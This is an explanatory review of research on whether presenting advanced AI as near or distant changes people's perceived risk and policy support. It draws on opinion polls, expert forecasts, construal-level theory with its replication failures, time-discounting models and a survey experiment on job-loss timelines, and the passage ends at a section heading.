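# Describing advanced AI as imminent or distant: effects on perceived risk

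## What a timeline framing is and what audiences already expect

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasts differ by decades. Some people who work on the technology expect systems that match skilled professionals within a few years, and others expect them around the middle of the century or later. Anyone who warns the public, a government or fellow researchers about such systems has to decide which date to put in the warning, or whether to give a date at all. A timeline framing is a message that presents advanced AI as arriving soon or late, while the rest of the message stays as constant as possible. Here are two constructed examples:

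> Some researchers expect AI that can replace most human workers by 2029. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control such systems. Governments should require independent safety tests before companies build them.

> Some researchers expect AI that can replace most human workers by 2059. Nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under reliable control. Governments should require independent safety tests before companies build them.

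The texts differ by one digit, and there are two rival predictions about its effect. The first is that 2029 makes the danger feel close, because it falls within the reader's current job or a child's time at school, so the reader worries more and wants the government to act. The second is that a reader who thinks such AI is fifty years off, or impossible, will take 2029 for an exaggeration and discount everything else, including the sentence about control, which doesn't depend on the date.

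Both predictions could hold at once, for different readers. An average change near zero could then mean that nobody's perceived risk changed, or that it rose for some readers and fell for others. Much depends on prior belief, meaning what a person thought before reading the message.

Transformative AI is AI able to change society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, though some studies use the term for AI that can replace most human workers, as the messages above do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. The two may not arrive together. A system could transform the economy while still failing at some kinds of intellectual work, and an AGI that cost far more than human staff might change little at first. Survey designers also write their own definitions, so a date is hard to interpret without the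 definition used.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A timeline framing could change when a person expects advanced AI, how much they worry, how likely they think harm is, or which policies they support. Recent polls show that these don't always go together, so treating them as one quantity called "concern" would hide the differences.

Perceived risk is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, and researchers often measure it together with worry. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 to rate how risky AI will be on a five-point scale. One of the top two points was chosen by 48.6% for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. An experimenter who asks about risk to society therefore starts from about twice the baseline of one who asks about risk to the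 respondent. In the same sample, 61.2% at least somewhat agreed that they support research involving AI, so a high risk rating doesn't amount to opposition.

The gap is even wider between how likely people think a risk is and how much they prioritize it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was possible but did not put AI in their top two.

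Many more people worry about an AI catastrophe than think one is likely. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Its sample and wording differ from The Argument's, but a gap in this direction is reasonable because people can worry about an event they think improbable if it is bad enough.

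Policy support was higher still. In the Quinnipiac sample, 86% backed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. At least 13% of the sample must therefore have supported the standards without being concerned about survival. When 86% already agree with a policy, no wording can raise agreement by much, so an experiment on messages that uses such a question may find no effect for that reason alone. Asking respondents to rank AI against the cost of living or health care leaves far more room for an effect.

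### How a survey experiment tests a message

Polls like these describe what people think at one moment. They can't show how an expected date affects opinion, because people who already expect AI soon differ from others in many other ways. A survey experiment addresses this by randomly assigning respondents to different messages and comparing their answers. With enough people, the young, the anxious and the technically trained are spread about equally across the groups, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the messages. Survey experiments are a standard tool in research on opinion about AI. The *Topline questionnaire* from an earlier US survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, records that respondents were equally likely to be placed in each experimental group.

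Most designs include a control group, whose members read a message with no date, an unrelated text, or nothing. Without this group, a researcher who finds that people worry more after reading "2029" than "2059" can't tell whether the early date alarmed them or the late date reassured them.

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether the message changed what it was meant to change. For a timeline framing, the natural check is to ask respondents how soon they now think advanced AI will arrive, or how close it feels. If worry is equal in all the groups and the check also shows no difference, respondents either didn't notice the early date or didn't believe it, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether closeness matters. If the check shows a difference but worry is still equal, the result is direct evidence against the urgency prediction. This distinction matters for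 interpreting the experiment that assigned Americans to texts with the dates 2026, 2030 or 2060.

The usual measure of how much a message did is the effect size d: the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Take 1,000 people who rate their worry from 1 to 7. The 500 who read the 2029 message average 4.5, the 500 who read the 2059 message average 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

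d = (4.5 − 4.2) / 1.5 = 0.2.

By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen reader of the early date is more worried than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Whether that result is credible depends on the sample size. With 500 people per group, chance typically shifts d by about 0.06 in either direction, so 0.2 stands out clearly. With 50 per group, chance typically shifts it by about 0.2, so the same result could easily be noise.

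Researchers can show that a date affects readers' answers by randomly assigning them versions of a text that differ only in the date, but this doesn't show why the answers changed. Readers may infer from an earlier date that today's systems are stronger than they seemed, that there is less time to prepare, or that the speaker is prone to hype. Researchers need to ask further questions to find out which inferences affected the answers.

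### What forecasters expect

Whether 2029 sounds early depends on what the audience already expected. The most careful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

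The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay AGI's arrival under this definition. Panelists also forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it first exists.

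On this definition, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These forecasts all assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives the overall probability, so the experts' 50% by 2050 becomes roughly 40%, and their 25% by 2039 becomes 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance is 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The arithmetic is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates what the panel forecast.

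Forecasts are much earlier for a narrower milestone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human expert effort, that it completes at a given success rate. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more, the median expert chose 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The same experts therefore give a date of 2030 or 2050 depending on the milestone, so a writer can choose an early or late date for a warning without misreporting them.

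The public's forecast of 2037 already looks far too late. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there would take fewer than two more doublings.

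The public on the panel also expects AI to have a smaller impact than the experts and superforecasters do. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, nearer to credit cards than to electricity.

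The groups that expected AI to advance sooner gave higher estimates of harm, but they were also more hopeful about its overall effect. The next wave, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who had given the earliest dates for eight-hour tasks, put it at 70%, followed by experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters were also the most likely to expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, at 69.8%, against 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. A plausible explanation is that people who think AI is powerful expect more benefit and more harm from it, and expect both sooner. If that is right, the link between early dates and high estimates of harm in these data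 is not evidence that hearing an early date would raise anyone's estimate.

### What the public expects

Outside forecasting panels, the answers scatter widely. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, sent a survey to a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 completed it. For each of six developments respondents first chose whether AI will or will not lead to it. Those who chose "will" then picked a period. Four of the six, as percentages of everyone who gave a usable answer:

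| Development | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22.1 | 35.2 | 21.2 | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9.0 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 59.1 |
| Computers or robots do all types of jobs as well as humans | 4.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 71.6 |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 3.1 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 66.1 |

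Most Swedes, then, had no date in mind for human-level AI. Among the 28% who expected it, the median answer fell in the 11 to 15 year band, or about 2035 to 2039. That is earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median, even though the milestone includes manual work. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines able to do every job. Perhaps they could imagine a machine that outwits everyone but can't do some manual jobs, or perhaps their answers weren't very settled. Among those who gave a date for superintelligence, people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher tended to put it later, though the correlation was weak (0.14).

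Americans give much earlier dates. The most recent large US poll to ask for them appears to be the one reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Interviewers surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years, while 49% expected "superhuman" AI within five. Very few answered "never".

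The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the wording of the questionnaire matters. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reproduces the descriptions that respondents read. One named companies that are working on expert-level AI. In another, respondents read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks". Everyone in the poll therefore read something close to a message that advanced AI is coming soon, and there was no control group to show how they would have answered without it. Even so, few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

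Another poll from the same month is hard to reconcile with these figures. YouGov interviewed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo in late October 2025, and Android Central reported that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Taken at face value, the two results contradict each other, because half the country can't expect superhuman AI by 2030 if three fifths think it will probably never come. Many people evidently have no firm view and base their answer on the question they are asked.

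Americans also gave early dates in older surveys. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, from a report of January 2019, found that Americans collectively gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2026, much sooner than experts did at the time. Respondents with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a US research group, asked for dates without defining its terms. The median answers were two years to AGI, five to human-level AI and five to superintelligence, although most specialists would treat the first two as nearly the same thing. On the narrow software question in LEAP, however, the public's date is later than the experts'. Lay people seem to guess earlier dates for vague, grand labels than for a concrete task with a number attached.

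Some audiences expect advanced AI much sooner than both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most of these US respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. The general public may also be starting to expect advanced AI sooner. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

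These dates aren't directly comparable because the surveys asked about different things. LEAP's AGI covers non-physical work and has a cost limit, the Swedish question covers every type of job, the Future of Life Institute's expert-level AI needs only "a wide range of tasks", and the Sentience Institute let respondents decide what the term meant. The answer options also differed. Fors Connolly and colleagues made people choose between "will" and "will not" before asking about dates, and 72% chose "will not" for AI that does all jobs. Bryson Gillette listed "never" as one of eight options, and hardly anyone chose it. Some of the difference between the Swedish and American results probably comes from the questionnaires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that rewording a question substantially changes the dates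 that even AI researchers give.

Readers would come to the message dated 2029 with very different expectations. Fewer than one in twenty of the Swedish respondents expected machines that do every job within five years, so 2029 would have been earlier than nearly all of them expected. About half of the Americans polled a year later expected expert-level AI by autumn 2027, so 2029 might seem late to them. The seven in ten Swedish respondents who answered "never" would consider both 2029 and 2059 wrong. Changing the date would not address their doubt that such AI will come at all.

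## How distance in time is supposed to change judgements of risk

Construal-level theory, the best-known psychological theory of distance, holds that people picture distant things more abstractly than near things, and that this changes which features of an event they weigh when they judge it or decide what to do. Researchers have applied it to voting, health, computer security and, in some studies, climate change. For warnings about AI, it implies that dating a catastrophe to 2029 rather than 2059 could make some readers worry less, contrary to what common sense suggests.

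### From distance to abstraction

The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began with distance in time in 1998, and later work added three more kinds of distance. Something is psychologically distant if it will happen next year rather than tomorrow, in another city rather than here, to a stranger rather than a friend, or with a 5% chance rather than a 95% chance. All four kinds are measured from the self in the here and now, so the theory predicts that they affect thinking in the same way.

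Distance in time affects construal level, which is how abstractly or concretely a person pictures something. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a piece of pie, which a person can picture concretely, as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust, or abstractly, as a dessert. Distance should push people towards the abstract version, the paper explains, because abstract descriptions are more likely to still apply in another time or place. For example, a request to "play some music" makes sense even in a decade or country without CDs, where "play a CD" would be useless.

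An abstract picture of an option keeps its central features and drops the details, so distance should give the central features more influence on choice. Liberman and Trope classed desirability (how good the outcome would be) as central and feasibility (how easily one could bring it about) as secondary. Somebody who agrees to give a lecture abroad next year may think mainly about the honour at first, and worry about the visa only in the final week.

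In 2002 Sagristano, Trope and Liberman extended the argument to gambles, where the prize corresponds to desirability and the odds to feasibility. People should care more about the odds of a gamble they will play soon, and more about the prize if they will play much later. Low likelihood should have the same effect as a long delay. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Todorov, Goren and Trope (2007) in which people rated how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns. As the campaigns became less likely to take place, people became more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing to sign up for those that were merely feasible.

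### An AI catastrophe in 2029 or in 2059

These studies concerned options that a person might want. To apply them to a danger, we have to replace desirability with how bad the catastrophe would be, and feasibility with how it could happen and how likely that is. A reader told to expect the catastrophe in 2029 should then ask how it would happen, including which system would do it, on whose computers, and why nobody would switch it off. A reader who can't answer may conclude that it won't happen. A reader given 2059 has less reason to check the steps against the chatbot on their phone, and should think more about the scale of the loss.

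An invented example shows how the date could either raise or lower perceived risk. Suppose a reader scores threats from 0 to 10 for plausibility and badness, then averages the two scores, with 70% of the weight on plausibility if the date is early and 70% on badness if it is late. Human extinction by some unexplained route might score 2 for plausibility and 9 for badness, which gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 with the early date and 6.9 with the late one. Large-scale bank fraud by AI agents might score 8 and 5, which gives 7.1 with the early date and 5.9 with the late one. On this account, an early date strengthens a warning about a harm people can easily imagine and weakens one that relies on the size of the stakes.

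The same reasoning applies to the policy in the message. If companies could build dangerous systems by 2029, a reader may wonder who would run the independent safety tests and whether the testers could be ready in time. If the date is 2059, agreeing that somebody should test such systems may be enough for the reader to support the policy. An early date could therefore reduce support for a sensible but difficult policy, even among people who accept the date.

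Many readers also think that AI of this kind is improbable. For them, a catastrophe in 2029 is close in time but remote in likelihood, so the two distances should have opposite effects. The theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger. Soderberg and colleagues' review excluded experiments that varied two distances at once, and left how conflicting distances combine to future work. The theory is therefore hardest to apply to sceptics, whose reaction to an early date is already the most uncertain.

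### What time discounting predicts instead

A separate account comes closer to common sense. Time discounting is the tendency to give an outcome less weight the longer it is delayed. Psychologists often describe it with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), A is the size of the outcome, D is the delay in years, k is the person's discount rate, and V is the weight the outcome has today. If k = 0.1, a harm 2 years away keeps 1 / 1.2, or about 0.83, of its full weight, while a harm 36 years away keeps 1 / 4.6, or about 0.22. The early harm weighs almost four times as much, so the reader should worry more about it and be willing to give up more to prevent it. Suppose a safety rule would certainly prevent the harm but imposes a burden now that is half as large as the harm. The rule is worth having if the harm is 2 years away, but not if it is 36 years away.

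The size of the difference depends heavily on k. With k = 0.01, the two weights are 0.98 and 0.74, so the early date raises the weight by only a third. The formula also assumes the outcome will happen, but a date can change how likely a reader thinks it is, since more can happen in 36 years than in two. With k = 0.1, a reader who thinks the late catastrophe is more than about four times as likely as the early one should give the late one more weight, despite the discounting.

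Construal-level theory and discounting differ most clearly in their predictions about the effect of the harm's size. The discounting formula multiplies the size of the harm by a factor that falls with delay. The gap between a harm of 10 units and a harm of 100 units shrinks to 75 units at 2 years and to less than 20 at 36 years, so telling people that a catastrophe would be ten times worse should make more difference when the date is early. Construal-level theory predicts the reverse, because a late date is supposed to draw attention to how bad the outcome would be. An experiment could separate the two accounts by combining an early or late date with a small or large harm. Varying how well the message explains the route to catastrophe would be less useful, because both accounts predict that a good explanation helps an early warning more. Under discounting, this is because the explanation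 raises the probability of a harm that has been discounted only a little.

The discounting and abstraction accounts also differ on when a change of date matters most. In the discounting formula, moving a harm from 3 years away to 2 raises its weight by about 0.06, while moving it from 36 to 35 raises it by only 0.005. Soderberg and colleagues found signs of the opposite pattern for abstraction. Within the span of about a year that most studies covered, the same gap between two dates had a larger effect when both dates were further off, although this result disappeared when they removed three studies with unusually late starting points. They suggest that the results conflict because discounting studies usually show people two dates to compare, while abstraction studies show each person one. Most warnings about AI also give a single date, so a reader might not discount a lone "2059" as steeply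 as people do when they choose between two delays.

### Whether distance makes thinking abstract

All of construal-level theory's predictions about AI depend on the claim that distance makes thinking more abstract. Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of this direct effect and found an average effect size of 0.475. They separately combined 179 studies of its supposed "downstream" effects on evaluations, predictions and behaviour, and found an average of 0.526. Both figures are Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples, and are about medium by the usual convention.

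Such averages are too high if journals mostly publish studies that find an effect. Small studies then tend to report larger effects than big ones, and Soderberg and colleagues saw signs of this. When they applied trim and fill, a correction that adds hypothetical missing studies until the spread of results is symmetrical, the two averages fell to 0.299 and 0.383. They still preferred the uncorrected figures, arguing that imprecise measures make effects look smaller and so partly cancel the bias.

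Later analyses were much more critical. In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, a post on the blog Replication Index, Schimmack (2022) analysed 3,970 test results from 200 articles on the theory and estimated that only 14% would have been statistically significant without selective reporting. Some of those tests had nothing to do with the theory, so the estimate reflects the literature's research practices more than the strength of any particular claim. In an unpublished 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data Soderberg and colleagues had collected, using a newer method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis. According to Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, the corrected direct effect was close to zero, and the literature contained far more positive results than studies with so few participants should produce.

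A near-zero estimate from this method may understate a real effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* points out that the method averages over several models, one of which assumes no effect, and that this can pull the estimate towards zero. Corrections can show that a literature is unreliable, but researchers need new data to find out how large the effect is.

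In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood tested whether imagining a more distant time makes people think more abstractly. Ledgerwood had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, so the test did not come from opponents of the theory. They registered their analysis plan in advance and asked students in California to spend a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year later. The students then filled in the Behavior Identification Form, which Liberman and Trope had used in 1998. It lists 25 everyday activities and asks people to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For "locking a door", the options are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Among the 485 students analysed, those who imagined their lives a year later chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions, compared with 12.60 for those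 who imagined the next day (d = 0.28).

That effect is real, but much smaller than the meta-analysis had suggested for time. It also came from a laboratory where the researchers made sure that people thought about the right date. Sánchez and colleagues note that in the 2015 data, the average effect was 0.511 in laboratory experiments and only 0.145 in online ones. Researchers usually test messages about AI online, where respondents may read the date once and not think about it again.

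Sánchez and colleagues also listed the earlier experiments from other laboratories that had varied distance and used this questionnaire. Most had a few dozen participants and found the predicted effect. The exception was an unpublished 2009 study by Bar-Anan, which had 897 participants, more than twice as many as all the others combined, and found that the distant future made people's answers slightly more concrete.

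*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference, reported a broader check. Researchers chose 20 published studies at random and repeated each with 2.5 times the original number of participants, 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10 (a d below about 0.2). The random selection matters because critics who choose which studies to repeat can pick the weakest.

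### The multi-laboratory replication

Calderon and colleagues coordinated the largest test, published in its final journal version in 2026. The same group had already failed twice to reproduce the effect of likelihood on abstraction (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020). For the larger test, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions gathered usable answers from 11,775 people, with an average age of 21.6. Each laboratory randomly assigned its participants to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and then to a near or distant version.

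The experiment on time repeated Liberman and Trope's 1998 study. Its 2,941 participants imagined doing 19 activities from the Behavior Identification Form either "tomorrow" or "next year". On average, the next-year group chose 9.41 abstract descriptions and the tomorrow group 9.09. The effect size was d = 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original study, which had 32 participants. A random person from the next-year group would think more abstractly than one from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time with an effect of 0.92, but 52% of the time with an effect of 0.08, where 50% would mean no difference.

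The effects of spatial distance and likelihood were also small, at 0.04 and 0.03. The effect of social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, at −0.27, apparently because the abstract descriptions sound more positive and people chose kinder descriptions for somebody like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the social effect disappeared.

Besides the studies above, Darwent (2012) and Kane and colleagues (2012) used the same questionnaire with future dates.

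| Study | Participants | Effect of a distant date on abstraction (d or g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope (1998) | 32 | 0.92 | 0.18 to 1.66 |
| Bar-Anan (2009, unpublished) | 897 | −0.18 | −0.32 to −0.05 |
| Darwent (2012) | 150 | 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| Kane and colleagues (2012) | about 38 | 0.32 | −0.30 to 0.95 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,941 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |

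These average about 0.07 when weighted by number of participants. The calculation is crude because the instructions differed, but the smallest study was clearly misleading about the size of the effect. An experiment needs almost 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, and the median study in the earlier literature had 70. In 2022, before the laboratories started collecting data, Schimmack predicted that the project would find effects below 0.2, which was correct for distance in time.

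Defenders of the theory responded in a 2026 commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They objected that the samples included many inattentive participants and non-native speakers of the study's language, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded. They added that the manipulation checks didn't test the manipulations participants actually received.

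Some of these complaints have more support in the data than others. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants couldn't correctly say when the activities were supposed to take place, which is a lot for such a simple instruction. Excluding them left the effect at 0.08, but its interval then just included zero. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that results varied by country or language, but that comparison is little help in detecting translation problems shared by many laboratories, or problems among people answering in a second language. Adjusting for how positive the descriptions sounded raised the effect of time, but only to 0.12.

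The objection about manipulation checks is partly fair, because the laboratories didn't ask participants in the main experiment whether the activities felt close or distant as they answered. To avoid influencing people's answers, they instead had each participant rate a manipulation from an experiment that person hadn't taken part in. Participants who rated this one felt "next year" to be much further away than "tomorrow" (d = 0.98), so the words do convey distance.

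The commentary also contains a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time on abstraction. The interval that Calderon and colleagues reported for time also lay just above zero, so these results contradict the original analysis less than they might seem to. Somebody choosing a date for a warning needs to know whether the effect is large enough to notice, and a real effect can still be tiny. Calderon and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but its main proposal is that psychologists revise the theory openly as evidence accumulates and stop declaring it a success or a failure.

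Other methods may also find more of an effect. The Behavior Identification Form covers only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between why and how people do something. *Level of Detail in Near and Far Future Imagined Events*, by Levit, Grinfeld and colleagues including Trope and Liberman, asked people how much detail they saw when they imagined an event. Across six studies with 1,749 participants, people saw less detail in distant events. This measure is closer to the question "how would that actually happen?", but the study that tested time compared people nearer to retirement with younger people, and the older group had practical reasons to have thought about retirement already. Another preprint, *A case study for optimizing research paradigms*, reports a significant effect of time on abstraction when the same people consider both near and distant events. That design is more like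 a debate between one speaker who expects AI in 2029 and another who expects it in 2059 than like an article that gives one date.

### What the failed replications leave open

This evidence doesn't directly show whether an early date makes people worry. Calderon and colleagues measured how people describe locking a door or painting a room, not fear, perceived risk or support for a policy, and they deliberately left downstream effects out of the project. When they chose which studies to repeat, they also excluded experiments that asked about feasibility and desirability, because they didn't regard those ratings as direct measures of abstraction. The project therefore didn't test the part of the theory that matters most for AI warnings.

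If a distant date barely changes abstraction, it can't change worry much through abstraction. Suppose, generously, that a shift of one standard deviation in abstraction changed worry by half a standard deviation. A shift of 0.08 standard deviations in abstraction would then change worry by 0.04, and a researcher would need nearly 20,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small direct effect could produce the large downstream effects in the older literature. Either something other than abstraction produced those effects, or they too are exaggerated.

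The few attempts to repeat downstream findings favour the second explanation, at least in part. Calderon and colleagues describe the earlier replications, most of which concerned downstream effects, as a mixture of partial successes, null results and reversals. Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, discusses attempts to test whether distance affects the choice between better odds and a larger prize. In an experiment by Maglio and colleagues, New Yorkers chose between an 80% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $200. The $200 gamble attracted 40% of those told the draw was in Chicago and 17% of those told it was in New York. An earlier study by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, with similar gambles, had found a difference in the opposite direction that could have been due to chance. Trautmann then asked 174 Dutch students to choose between a 15% chance of €180 and a 45% chance of €60, either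 for themselves or for an acquaintance in a distant town. The €180 gamble attracted 28% of those choosing for themselves and 25% of those choosing for the acquaintance, so distance made no clear difference.

These gambles varied place and social distance, not time, so they don't refute the 2002 claim that people give more weight to the odds when a gamble is soon and to the prize when it is later. Trautmann concludes more generally that the theory is too loosely specified to predict which changes to an experiment should matter, so its supporters can explain almost any failed replication by some difference in the set-up. The weights of 70% and 30% in the AI example had to be invented for the same reason.

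Discounting doesn't depend on abstraction, so the failed replications aren't evidence against it. They also aren't evidence against more ordinary reasons to worry about an early date, such as having less time to prepare or expecting to be alive when it happens. A date might also prompt readers to ask how a catastrophe would happen simply because they know what computers can do this year, even if there is no general link between distance and abstract thought.

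The dates in the AI debate are also far outside the range psychologists have tested. Nearly all the experiments on time in the 2015 meta-analysis compared points a year or less apart, and the multi-laboratory replication used "next year" as its distant condition. By that standard, a catastrophe in 2029 is distant. If thinking stops getting more abstract beyond the first year or so, moving the date from 2059 to 2029 would hardly change how people picture the event. If it keeps getting more abstract over decades, the change could be larger than in any of these experiments.

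## An experiment that gave Americans three different dates

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, political scientists at the University of California, Merced and Syracuse University, ran an experiment similar to comparing the 2029 and 2059 messages. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read one of three short texts, which dated job losses from "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of policies to deal with it.

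The three dates were about two, six and 36 years away at the time, a far wider range than in most psychological experiments on temporal distance. If respondents had believed the dates and discounted delayed harms according to the formula with k = 0.1, the 2026 group should have been much more worried than the 2060 group.

### What people read and answered

UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the texts participants read. In each text, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace human workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The control group received no timeline.

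Respondents then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including job retraining, limits on automation, more funding for AI research, and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The time estimates also serve as a rough check on whether the dates respondents were given changed their expectations.

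Menon and Zhang based the study on construal-level theory. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, they expected shorter timelines to increase demand for retraining and a basic income. The theory doesn't strictly imply this, because an early date could also lower worry under it. The results are therefore weak evidence about the theory and much better evidence about whether changing the date in a warning changes readers' views.

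### Two accounts of the results

The press release and the abstract differ on whether shorter timelines raised worry. The UC Merced release first reports that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. It later reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read distant dates, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. These statements are consistent only if "slightly more anxious" describes a difference small enough to be chance. Menon and Zhang's abstract is a better guide than a summary for the general public, and it reports that shorter timelines generally did not raise concern.

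The release is also unclear about expected dates. It reports that shorter timelines didn't meaningfully change people's views on when job losses would occur, but also that respondents who read about the rapid development of models such as Claude and ChatGPT expected automation somewhat sooner. Both statements could be true if the change was small, or if all three texts brought people's estimates forward by about the same amount. Menon and Zhang say people "don't dramatically revise their expectations", even when they read that human-level AI could be a few years away.

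If the dates barely changed people's expectations, the experiment can't show much about what happens when a risk feels closer. The UC Merced abstract connects the results to a wider literature in which making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase their support for policies against it. But few respondents can have felt much closer to a danger they still expected at about the same time as before. The experiment does answer a more practical question, since printing an earlier date in a short text apparently doesn't make the public noticeably more worried.

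A made-up example shows how the experiment could have missed a real effect of closeness. Suppose the 2026 text made automation feel closer by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of closeness raised worry by 0.3 standard deviations. Worry would then rise by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 4,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, but Menon and Zhang's groups had about 610 each. Yet anyone the text fully convinced would become considerably more worried.

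When Menon and Zhang combined the three dated groups and compared them with the control group, they found that readers of the dated texts were more concerned about technological unemployment, although their policy preferences were no different. The increase in concern was modest, according to the release. The dates may have had little to do with it, because the texts also contained an expert prediction that AI could replace teachers and programmers. Unless the control group read the same prediction without a date, the prediction alone could account for the increase. The simplest interpretation is that people worry slightly more after reading that experts expect AI to replace workers, regardless of the predicted date.

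### How small an effect the experiment could detect

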